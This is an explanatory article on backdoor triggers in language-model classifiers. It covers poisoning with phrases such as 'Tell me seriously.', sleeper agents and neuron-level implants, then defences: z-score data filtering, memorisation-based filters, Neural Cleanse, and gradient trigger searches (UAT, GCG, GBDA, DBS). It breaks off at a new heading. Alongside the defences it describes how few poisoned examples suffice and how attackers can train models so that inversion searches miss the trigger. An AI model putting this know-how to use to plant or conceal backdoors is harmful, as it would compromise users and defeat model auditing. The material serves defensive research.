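# Recovering hidden backdoor triggers from their link to a target label

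## Backdoors, triggers and what the person checking a model can see

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. The model behaves as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker, usually a word or short phrase, the model gives the output the attacker wants. In most of the backdoors that researchers study, the attacker slips examples that pair the trigger with that output into the training data, and the model learns the pairing.

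The pairing also gives the defender something to look for. After training, the trigger reliably produces the output, even though nothing in the trigger's meaning justifies it. Researchers call this kind of unwarranted link between an input feature and a label a spurious correlation. A defender who has the training data can look for the link there, but one who has only the model has to look for it in the model's behaviour and work back to the trigger words.

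### A review classifier with a secret phrase

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Flan-T5-small, a small language model from Google, on IMDB film reviews until it could label a review positive or negative. For a second version, they added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to some of the negative training reviews and labelled those reviews positive. The poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the data) was only 0.5%.

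In the second model, adding the phrase to a negative review made the model label it positive every time on the test set. Without the phrase, the model labelled 90.9% of test reviews correctly, against 92% for the version that Li and colleagues trained on untouched data. Someone with both models could notice the difference, which is eleven extra mistakes per thousand reviews. With only the backdoored model, they would see a small classifier with a respectable score, and they couldn't tell from the score that a phrase of three ordinary English words changes its output.

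A defender can't find the trigger by trying every possible phrase, because there are too many. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. "Tell me seriously" is three tokens long. Flan-T5-small has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which allows some 27 trillion three-token phrases. The Qwen3 models, a newer family that Li and colleagues also tested, have more than 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 quadrillion. The defender also doesn't know that the trigger is three tokens long.

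The review model is a classifier, which chooses from a fixed set of labels and assigns each one a probability. Li and colleagues made a language model work as a classifier by giving it the review, a question about the review's sentiment and the trigger, if there was one, in that order, and counting only the probabilities of the answers "positive" and "negative". The attacker's chosen answer, here "positive", is the target label. With two labels, or seven, a defender can search for a trigger that leads to each label in turn.

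A generative model writes free text, one token after another, and an attacker can choose any text at all as the target sequence, or a whole kind of output such as insecure code. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such models, which they call sleeper agents, as following one of two probability distributions over the output $y$ depending on whether the trigger $T$ occurs in the input $x$:

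$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p_t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The same formula fits the review classifier, where $p_t$ puts nearly all the probability on "positive". With free text, the defender no longer has a short list of targets to try.

### How poisoned examples plant the rule

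Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that each example's label becomes more probable given its text. The model learns from ordinary reviews that "tedious" goes with negative and "captivating" with positive. A poisoned review is full of words like "tedious" but is labeled "positive". The poisoned reviews all contain the added phrase, which almost no other review has, so the easiest way to fit them is to let the phrase outweigh the rest of the text.

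This is dirty-label poisoning, which *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines as replacing the true label with the one the attacker has chosen. A person reading through the data may notice a furious review marked positive. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the phrase only to reviews that really are positive. Every label is then correct, but the phrase still appears repeatedly with one label, which creates the spurious correlation.

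Clean-label poisoning should be the weaker attack, because the model is never trained on a negative review that contains the phrase but is labelled positive. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, reports that clean-label attacks are stealthier but succeed less often. On text, they can still succeed often. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of poisoning on language models, and by adjusting the amount of poison they could make either kind work more than 80% of the time in a low setting and more than 95% in a high one.

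What counts as a clean label is also less obvious for text. An attacker can change an image slightly without changing what it shows, but small edits to a sentence easily alter its meaning, and the old label may then be wrong. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats cleanness as a matter of degree, which depends on whether a human would give the altered examples the same labels. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) finds that dirty-label and clean-label backdoors differ systematically in the features that language models compute internally, so a defence that works on one kind may not work on the other.

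The experiments in *BadLLM-TG* (2026) use a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical style of writing and a fixed sentence structure as triggers. A search through the vocabulary might recover the first two. It can't return a style, though it might find some words typical of biblical writing. "Tell me seriously" is comparatively easy to search for because it is a phrase, but its words are so bland that nobody would think to remove them.

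### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

For the review classifier, the attack success rate is measured on negative reviews. A positive review that stays positive after someone adds the phrase is not evidence that the trigger works, so counting such reviews would inflate the rate. Researchers report the rate together with clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both to be high, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports that more poison raises the attack success rate and degrades clean performance. In the running example, half a percent of poison was enough for complete success and lowered accuracy by about one point.

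### Why people check models they download

Training a large model is expensive, so people reuse each other's. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this helps attackers, who can reach many users by compromising one popular model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists such compromised models among the risks of public model hubs such as Hugging Face, where an agent model, fine-tuned to carry out tasks with software tools, can contain behaviour that only a trigger activates.

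A backdoor in such an agent can cause much more harm than a wrong label on a film review. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft report on attacks against coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on somebody else's machine.

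Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from behaviour that the model has learned. Conventional malware scanners look for malicious code, not for a learned backdoor, which is stored as numbers among the model's other weights.

A backdoor need not come from training. The technique behind Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) is called Lazarus. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the researchers rewrote fewer than ten rarely active neurons to detect a trigger, such as a change of date, and force the agent to output an attacker's command. The altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the method,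 which requires the ability to modify the stored weights. This case is difficult for anyone looking for spurious correlations, because a backdoor written directly into the weights leaves no trace in any training set.

### What the defender has to work with

The searches a defender can run depend on what they have access to. The training data are the most direct evidence of poisoning. A defender who has them can count how often each word occurs with each label and compute a z-score, which measures how far that count departs from chance. Defenders often don't have the training data. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, give the example of a government agency that buys a trained model without the right to see its training set. The agency has only the weights and any traces the backdoor left in them.

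Someone with the weights can see everything the model computes, including its internal activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output. A customer using the model through an online service gets at most the output probabilities, and some services return only the answer. The probabilities are enough to calculate an important statistic, the margin, which is the probability of the target label minus the probability of the true one. A defender could therefore search for triggers without the weights in principle, but the number of queries makes this difficult in practice. Trying each of 30,000 single tokens on fifty reviews takes 1.5 million runs of the model, and testing two-token phrases would add more.

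Li and colleagues give their defender 50 clean examples, with correct labels and no trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost (2026)* stresses that such samples contain no clue to the trigger and are far too few to train an accurate replacement model. The defender uses them to test candidate phrases, adding each phrase to the reviews labelled negative and measuring how far the model's output moves towards "positive".

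Researchers disagree about whether a defender can count on having a clean model for comparison. Li and colleagues object that many earlier detectors need known clean models, and sometimes known poisoned ones, to set their thresholds, and that a defender who had a clean model for the task could use it instead. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) likewise assumes a defender with a clean test set but no trusted clean model. The objection is good when the clean model does the same job as the suspect. It is weaker when the comparison is with the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, since the base model may be trustworthy but unable to do the job. For Lazarus-style tampering, Microsoft's researchers say that reliable detection requires the original weights. Pogorelec reports that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to cause large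 changes in a few places. A backdoor introduced through poisoned fine-tuning data would presumably be harder to detect this way, because its changes would be mixed in with the broad ones.

The table below compares the main procedures. Blacklisting, in the third row, means excluding words that naturally suggest the target label, such as "magnificent" for a positive review.

| Procedure | Training data | Access to the model | Clean examples | Clean model |
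|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words against labels | Yes | None | No | No |
| Searching by margin | No | Output probabilities | Yes | No |
| Searching by margin, with blacklisting through internal activations | No | Weights | Yes | No |
| Scanning for memorised poison, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do | No | Weights | No | No |
| Comparing weights with the original | No | Weights | No | Yes |

### Four different questions about a suspect model

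"Finding the backdoor" can mean several things, and success at one often says little about the others.

The first is detection, which means deciding whether the model as a whole has a backdoor. Measuring it requires clean models as well as poisoned ones, since a detector that flags every model catches every backdoor. Li and colleagues used ten of each in every test. A positive result is enough reason to reject a downloaded model. Detection also helps the owner decide whether to attempt removing a backdoor, since removal can damage normal accuracy and makes little sense on a healthy model.

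Naming the target means also identifying which label the backdoor leads to. Li and colleagues give credit for a detection only if the method names the right label. A method that flags the review classifier as poisoned but suspects a trigger for "negative" gets no credit, because it has responded to something other than the backdoor.

Trigger inversion ideally recovers the planted trigger itself, in this case "Tell me seriously". Li and colleagues score recovery by the share of the planted tokens that appear in the recovered phrase. Recovering the actual phrase is the most useful result, because a company can then block it in incoming text, catch people who try to use it, and remove the poisoned examples from the training set. Detection can succeed without recovering the trigger. One of the two methods in *CSO-LLM* searches among the numerical vectors that stand for tokens inside the model,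 rather than among the tokens themselves, so it can flag a model without producing any words.

Finding a working trigger is easier than recovering the exact one, because any string that produces the attacker's output will do. Models often respond to fragments of the planted phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that single tokens from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in one small model, and they argue that a scanner therefore needs only a partial reconstruction. That seems right for exposing a compromised model, but a partial reconstruction is less satisfactory for filtering inputs, since a company that blocks the string it found may leave the attacker's own phrase working.

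A string that forces the target label does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Li and colleagues searched a clean version of their review classifier and found three-token strings that drove negative reviews to "positive" almost as strongly as the best strings did in the poisoned version.

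## Measuring the link between a word and a label in training data

A defender who has the training set can start by counting how often each word or phrase appears with each label. In the poisoned film reviews, the phrase "Tell me seriously" nearly always appears with the label "positive". So does "magnificent", although nobody planted that word. To use the counts, the defender needs a reason to suspect one link and not the other.

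### What makes a correlation spurious

A word is informative about a label if texts containing the word carry the label more often, or less often, than texts in general. Under the causal definition in *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), an informative word's correlation with the label is spurious if changing the word would not change the correct label. Eisenstein's example is "the pizza was amazing", in a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. The sentence is still positive if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy".

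By this test, a trigger's correlation with its target label is spurious, because adding "Tell me seriously." to a negative review doesn't make the review positive. The link between "magnificent" and "positive" is genuine, because changing "magnificent" to "dreadful" usually changes the correct label, meaning the one an honest reader would give. The test has to use the correct label because, in a poisoned dataset, the attacker changes the recorded label along with the phrase.

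Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even for "amazing", since a competent reader knows the word can be sarcastic or follow "not". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that matter but don't determine it on their own, such as "magnificent". Gardner and colleagues' definition makes sense for testing whether models understand language, but it is too broad for finding triggers because it makes every word of praise suspect. Eisenstein's definition is more useful here, but applying it requires someone who knows what the words mean, which a table of counts doesn't show.

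### The z-score

Gardner and colleagues tested for such correlations with a standard statistic, the z-score. He, Xu and colleagues (2023) turned it against backdoors in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*:

$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples that contain the word, and $p$ is the share of those examples with the label in question. $p_0$ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label, which He and colleagues set to the label's share of the whole training set. The denominator is the typical distance between $p$ and $p_0$ expected from chance alone, so $z$ is the number of such distances between them.

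In an invented dataset with two equally common labels, $p_0 = 0.5$. If three words each occur in 200 reviews, the denominator is about 0.035 for each. A trigger that always appears with "positive" scores 0.5/0.035, or 14.1. An ordinary word that appears with "positive" 60% of the time scores 2.8, and "magnificent", which appears with it 95% of the time, scores 12.7. The score clearly separates the trigger from the ordinary word but barely separates it from "magnificent".

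The score also grows with the square root of $n$, so a common word that is only mildly associated with a label can score as high as a trigger. A word that appears in 800 reviews, 75% of them positive, also scores 14.1. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They raised the threshold to a $z$ of roughly 5 to account for testing 28,000 words at once, but a very large number of words still exceeded it. The highest-scoring words for the "neutral" label were "for" and "to".

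Triggers built from common words cause the opposite problem. Suppose that "seriously" appears in 1,000 reviews, evenly split between positive and negative, and an attacker adds 60 poisoned ones labeled positive. The word's share of positive reviews rises only to 53%, for a score of 1.8, which is too low to stand out. The full phrase "Tell me seriously" scores 7.7 if no honest reviewer used it. The count therefore exposes the trigger only if the defender counts the right word or phrase, and the number of possible phrases grows quickly with their length.

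Triggers can be confused with genuine features whichever unit is chosen. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions about the data, a trigger is fundamentally indistinguishable from a feature already in the data. An attacker may not even need to poison anything, because some triggers occur naturally, such as a tennis ball in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Attackers can also use the z-score. The attack in *BITE* (2022) uses it to pick the word whose label distribution poisoning could skew the most, poisons the data with that word, and then picks another.

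### Filtering the training set

He and colleagues expected planted correlations to be much more extreme than natural ones. They computed a z-score for every word in a dataset and flagged any word whose score was about 18 or more standard deviations from the mean. They then deleted the training examples that paired a flagged word with its label and trained a model on the rest.

A second version of the filter uses grammar instead of words. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, and the filter scores the paths from the top of the tree to each word's part of speech. In this version, He and colleagues targeted syntactic triggers, where the attacker paraphrases a sentence into a rare structure without inserting a fixed word. For example, "It's a charming and often affecting journey" becomes "when he's charming, he's charming". By default, they ran the grammar filter before the word filter.

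They tested the combination on four datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST-2), tweets labeled as offensive or not (OLID), news items sorted into four topics (AG News), and pairs of questions and sentences labeled by whether the sentence answers the question (QNLI). The first attack inserted rare strings such as "tq" and "cf", the second inserted a fixed sentence such as "I watched this movie", and the third was the syntactic attack. Each time, they poisoned 20% of the training data and trained BERT, a language model widely used for classification. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after filtering. The figures in brackets are for a model trained on unpoisoned data, which also mislabels some of the triggered texts.

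| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Syntactic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 → 9.0 (9.0) | 100 → 3.4 (2.9) | 95.9 → 29.7 (16.9) |
| OLID | 99.9 → 32.8 (32.6) | 100 → 37.1 (38.5) | 99.9 → 59.3 (59.0) |
| AG News | 99.9 → 0.7 (0.6) | 99.7 → 0.7 (0.7) | 99.8 → 99.5 (4.1) |
| QNLI | 100 → 5.6 (5.4) | 100 → 5.2 (4.2) | 99.1 → 19.1 (3.9) |

The filter worked about as well as a filter can against inserted words and sentences. The attack success rate on OLID was still 33% after filtering, but the rate for an unpoisoned model is no lower. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on average, even though the filter removed many clean examples. Only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, but filtering cut the training sets to between 56% and 81% of their original size.

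The syntactic attack on AG News is the exception. The filter removed about 92% of the poisoned examples, but the backdoor survived intact because the remaining ones still made up about 2% of the training data.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because their poisoning rate of 20% is forty times that of the "Tell me seriously" model and because attacks have changed. He and colleagues also tested the syntactic attack at 1%, where the word filter still cut its success on SST-2 from about 76% to 38%. In *SEEP* (2024), much the same team tried their filter on an attack that swaps words for synonyms, so that no single word has to be strongly linked to the label. Attack success stayed between 94% and 99% on all four datasets. Their replacement method tracks the model during training, treats the examples it becomes most confident about as likely poison, and then adds the examples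 closest to them in the model's internal representation. This cut the synonym attack's success to between 16% and 29% on three datasets, but only to 77% on OLID.

Most later filters do not count how often words appear with labels. *GradSentry* (2026) examines the gradient of each fine-tuning example, which is the change to the weights that the example calls for, and flags examples whose gradients are spread unusually widely across directions. Part of the reason for avoiding counts is that they require labelled data. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that filtering out words that correlate with a label works only for classification. Looking for odd text in general is a poor substitute. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones, in which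 most of the set-ups caught none of the poisoned examples.

### Why a few examples are enough

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor as a form of memorisation. Language models can memorise whole training examples, usually because those examples occur many times. With a backdoor, the model memorises an element that many otherwise different examples share, such as a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a style. Under the paper's definition, a model has memorised a trigger with strength $\beta$ if, for any input that lacks the trigger and doesn't already get the target label, adding the trigger produces that label with probability at least $\beta$.

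They offer a theorem to explain why repetition matters. If the trigger occurs in $N$ training examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ the model's error on new triggered inputs is less than its error on the training ones plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log d + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $d$ is the number of different models that training could have produced. The term shrinks as $N$ grows, which is the claim. But $d$ is astronomically large for a neural network. BERT has about 110 million weights, and if each is a 32-bit number, the bound promises nothing until the trigger has occurred more than a billion times. Real backdoors need a few dozen or a few hundred examples, so the theorem can't be what explains them.

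Wang and colleagues poisoned a smaller version of SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences. The attack worked less than half the time with 25 or fewer poisoned examples, but 89% of the time with about 59, a poisoning rate of 0.85%.

A backdoor's success seems to depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number needed varies by task. In the 161 training runs of *SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors in a model that calls software tools, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

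Clean data can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small poisoned set may fail to plant a backdoor by itself but plants one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They attribute this to the ambiguity of poisoned examples on their own. A model trained only on furious reviews that contain an added phrase and are marked "positive" could learn that all reviews are positive. Ordinary furious reviews marked "negative" rule that out, leaving the added phrase as the only explanation for the different labels.

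### Correlation in the data and effect on the model

How often a label accompanies a word is a fact about the dataset. How far the word pushes a trained model towards that label is a fact about the model, and the two can come apart. For a classifier, the push is the average change in the margin when someone adds the word $w$ to clean examples that don't have the target label:

$$\text{effect}(w) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[\text{margin}(x + w) - \text{margin}(x)\big]$$

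Gardner and colleagues compared the two quantities directly. For each label in SNLI they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest, and gave a trained model each word with no other text. The model assigned the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability after the high-scoring words. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the gap was only 2 points. So models do absorb the correlations in their data, but unevenly, and a z-score is a poor guide to how strongly. (A lone word is also a strange input, as Gardner and colleagues admit, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.)

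Wang and colleagues' defence uses the data to find candidate triggers and the model to test them. It trains a model on the suspect data and lists every element that occurs in more than 0.5% of the examples, which in SST-2 reduces 15,104 words to 368. It then adds each candidate to examples that lack it. If the model gives one label more than 85% of the time, the defence deletes the examples containing that candidate. After testing all the candidates, it retrains the model. Averaged over three datasets and four attacks, this cut attack success from 93% to 11% and lowered accuracy by 0.85 points. Against clean-label poisoning, it cut attack success from 96% to 11%.

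The 0.5% cut-off looks like a weak point. The trigger "Tell me seriously", at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, would be right at the cut-off. In a dataset the size of AG News, the cut-off is 540 examples, so an attacker who needs only 250 could stay well below it.

In *SCOUT*, Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of nearly every word instead of using a frequency list. They train a small temporary model on the suspect data, delete each word in turn from the examples with the target label, and record how far the model's score for that label falls. They designed this for triggers that fit their context, such as "fever" in medical notes, which a check for odd wording would miss. However, *SCOUT* flags every word whose effect is above a chosen percentile, so it will always flag some words, even in a clean dataset.

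Measuring a word's effect on the model can also mistake genuine words for triggers. On a hate-speech dataset, Wang and colleagues' defence found the planted trigger "tq" but also flagged three common slurs, because adding a slur to almost any text made the model call it offensive. "Magnificent" would similarly push a film-review model towards a positive label, so some searches penalise words that naturally suggest the target label.

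A defender can measure the effect without the training data. Calculating the z-score requires the original examples, which the defender can't get without the data unless the model can be made to reproduce some of its memorised poison. Li and colleagues measure the effect with only the model and their 50 clean examples. But the training data also provides a finite list of phrases to check that includes the trigger, and a defender with only the model has to come up with those phrases.

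## Searching for a trigger when only the model is available

A defender who has only the model and a few clean examples can test one label at a time. For the film-review classifier, they first suppose that the target label is "positive" and look for the smallest addition that makes the model label a set of negative reviews all positive. They then repeat the search with "negative" as the target, using positive reviews. If the model has a backdoor, its target label should require an abnormally small addition, because the planted trigger alone is enough to produce that label. This search, called trigger inversion, gives the defender a suspicious label and a candidate trigger.

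### Neural Cleanse

The procedure comes from work on images. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) searched image classifiers for small patterns that make the classifier give any picture the same label. In most of the test models, the planted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image.

They describe a candidate trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for each pixel. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern covers the original. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives, for each pixel,

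$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it. For each label $y$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \ell(y, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's output, and $\ell$ is a loss that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in label $y$. The sum of the mask values, $|m|$, measures the trigger's size, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the size penalty. Without this penalty, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of the target. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger shrank but still worked on more than 99% of images.

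All these quantities vary smoothly, so the search can use gradient descent. At each step, it calculates the gradient, or how much the objective would change if each number in the mask and pattern rose slightly. It then shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the objective.

After searching every label, the defender has a list of trigger sizes and has to decide whether one is abnormally small. The average size is a poor guide to what is normal, because an abnormal value distorts it. Neural Cleanse uses medians instead. It takes each size's distance from the median size, and then the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). A label with trigger size $s$ gets the anomaly index

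$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the trigger sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as abnormal, but only abnormally small triggers are suspicious.

Suppose a model has five labels, with trigger sizes of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20. The median size is 95. The distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 75, and their median is 5. The last label's index is 75/(1.4826 × 5), or about 10, which is far above the cut-off. The next highest index is 1.3.

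In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had a label with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The test was less accurate at identifying the target label. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right label but also 23 clean ones. Searching all those labels took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the most suspicious labels and a random sample for comparison.

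Even in images, where the search is easiest, the recovered patterns were not exact copies of the planted ones, and only some were close. In a model that reads handwritten digits, the planted square covered 16 pixels and the recovered pattern had a size of 12. In two models poisoned by a different method, the recovered patterns were less than a fifth of the planted size and appeared in another part of the image. All of them still worked at least 97.5% of the time. The size penalty explains part of the difference because it removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

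### Why two or three labels are too few

The outlier test fails when a model has few labels. With two labels, the median is halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both sizes are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Both labels always get an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, even if one trigger is a hundred times larger than the other. With three labels, the index depends too much on chance. Sizes of 95, 100 and 101 give the first label an index of 3.4 only because the other two sizes happen to be close together.

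The test also assumes that most labels are clean, since the clean labels define what is normal. This assumption fails for a two-label model with a backdoor, because half its labels are targets. The problem matters for text because sentiment classifiers often have only two labels. Li and colleagues use an outlier test only for models with about five or more labels. For models with fewer labels, they compare the strongest result with a fixed threshold, which someone has to choose in advance.

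### The same search with text

For text, the trigger is a string $t$ that the defender adds to clean examples. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give the objective for a suspected target label $y$, which amounts to minimising

$$L(t, y) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[-\log p(y \mid x \oplus t)\big]$$

where $x \oplus t$ is an example with the string added, and the average covers clean examples that have other labels. The quantity in brackets is the cross-entropy. It is 0.01 when the model gives $y$ a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. In a two-label model, lowering it for an example always raises the margin.

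This objective has no size penalty. Text searches usually fix the length of the string in advance and compare how low the loss gets for each label. With images, a defender can start with a large trigger and shrink it. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains that this doesn't work for text, because a long enough string can easily flip every example even in a clean model, and there is no smooth way to shorten it.

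The bigger problem is that ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on tokens. It relies on small changes to the input, and a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The model receives each token as a whole number and looks it up in a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The gradient can't pass back through that lookup to the choice of token.

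Embeddings do vary smoothly, so a defender could adjust them directly. But BERT has only about 30,000 tokens, each a single point in a 768-dimensional space, and an unconstrained search will almost certainly end up between them. Liu and colleagues describe a sentiment model whose trigger was the word "immensity". An optimised embedding flipped the model's prediction on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", did so on only a quarter of them.

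Trying every string is also impractical. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token strings, and testing each one on just a single review would take over a century at a million strings a second.

### Swapping one token for another

One way round the problem is to keep a string of real tokens and use the gradient only to choose replacements. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, developed a method of this kind, known as UAT. It starts with a string such as "the the the", adds it to a batch of examples and calculates the gradient $g$ of the loss at the embedding $e$ of each token in the string. For a replacement token with embedding $e'$, the predicted change in the loss is

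$$(e' - e) \cdot g$$

This is a simple multiplication, so UAT can score the entire vocabulary without running the model for each token. It takes the few highest-scoring tokens for each position and works through the string from left to right, using the actual loss to decide which partial strings to keep. It then repeats the process with new examples.

The prediction is only reliable close to the current token. Suppose that embeddings had two numbers, the current token were at (0, 0), the gradient were (−2, 1) and the loss were 3. The predicted drop in loss would be 2 for a token at (1, 0) and 4 for a token at (3, 2). The second prediction must be wrong, because cross-entropy can't fall below zero. Real tokens are often far apart, so UAT can pick a replacement that has a large predicted drop but lowers the loss very little.

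Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, depends less on the prediction. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it, and each step works as follows:

1. Use the gradient to list the most promising replacements for every position in the string.
2. Draw a random batch of swaps from these lists.
3. Run the model on each swap in the batch to find its actual loss.
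4. Make the one swap that gives the lowest loss.

For example, 100 candidates at each of three positions give 300 possible swaps, and the model has to run on only some of them. GCG compares swaps across all positions, whereas an earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there.

UAT and GCG work with real tokens throughout, so their results don't have to be converted back into text. But a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck if the backdoor responds only to its complete phrase, because getting one word right doesn't lower the loss.

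*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes PEZ, a compromise that adjusts embeddings freely but calculates the gradient at the nearest real tokens at every step. The final string is therefore real text, and small adjustments can build up over many steps before a token changes.

### Mixing tokens together

A search can also let each position hold a mixture of tokens. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight $w$, and a function called softmax turns the weights into shares that add up to 1:

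$$a_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\tau)}$$

The model then receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these shares. The shares vary smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the tokens are mixed. If three tokens have weights of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a share of 51% at a temperature of 2, but over 99% at 0.2.

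Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used this idea in a method called GBDA. It treats the shares as probabilities and adds random noise to the weights at each step to imitate drawing a token at random. It then lowers the average loss over many such draws. To get real text, Guo and colleagues draw strings from the final probabilities and test them until one works or they reach a limit. Some strings fail even after the search reaches a low loss, because that loss was measured on mixtures of tokens, and the model may react differently to the individual tokens.

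UAT, GCG and GBDA were first developed to attack models without backdoors, so their original papers had no planted triggers to recover. Wallace and colleagues, for example, found that adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews cut a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%, although nobody had trained the model to respond to that phrase.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, designed a method specifically for backdoors, known as DBS. They found that a search at an ordinary temperature reaches extremely low losses in clean and backdoored models alike, because it settles on mixtures that no real text could produce. At a low temperature, each position is nearly a single token, but the search tends to get stuck on tokens that don't work well. DBS therefore changes the temperature as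 it goes:

1. Begin at a high temperature and lower the loss by gradient descent.
2. Check the loss at regular intervals. If it is below a set bound, halve the temperature and continue.
3. If the loss is above the bound, multiply the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the weights so that the search can get away from where it is stuck.
4. Save the string whenever every position has settled on one token and the loss is below the bound.

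The method depends on the planted trigger having a low loss at every temperature. If that is true, a high loss is a sign that the search has gone wrong and should back up. Most optimisation problems have no such sign, because nobody knows in advance how low the loss can go.

Shen and colleagues tested the two parts of this design on models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US research agency IARPA. DBS correctly classified 93% to 98% of the models in each of three tasks, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per task. When they left out the temperature changes, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, mostly because of false alarms. When they left out just the steps back up to a higher temperature, accuracy was 85% to 90%, because the search missed more backdoors.

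An attacker can undermine the assumption that the planted trigger produces a low loss. Yan and colleagues trained one backdoored model with few poisoned examples and small changes to the weights, and stopped once the backdoor worked. Its loss at the planted trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after more typical training, so a search could reach the right phrase and still reject it. They trained another model for much longer and with larger weight changes. Its loss gave almost no sign of the trigger except very close to it, so gradient descent had little chance of finding it.

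### Searching for whole words

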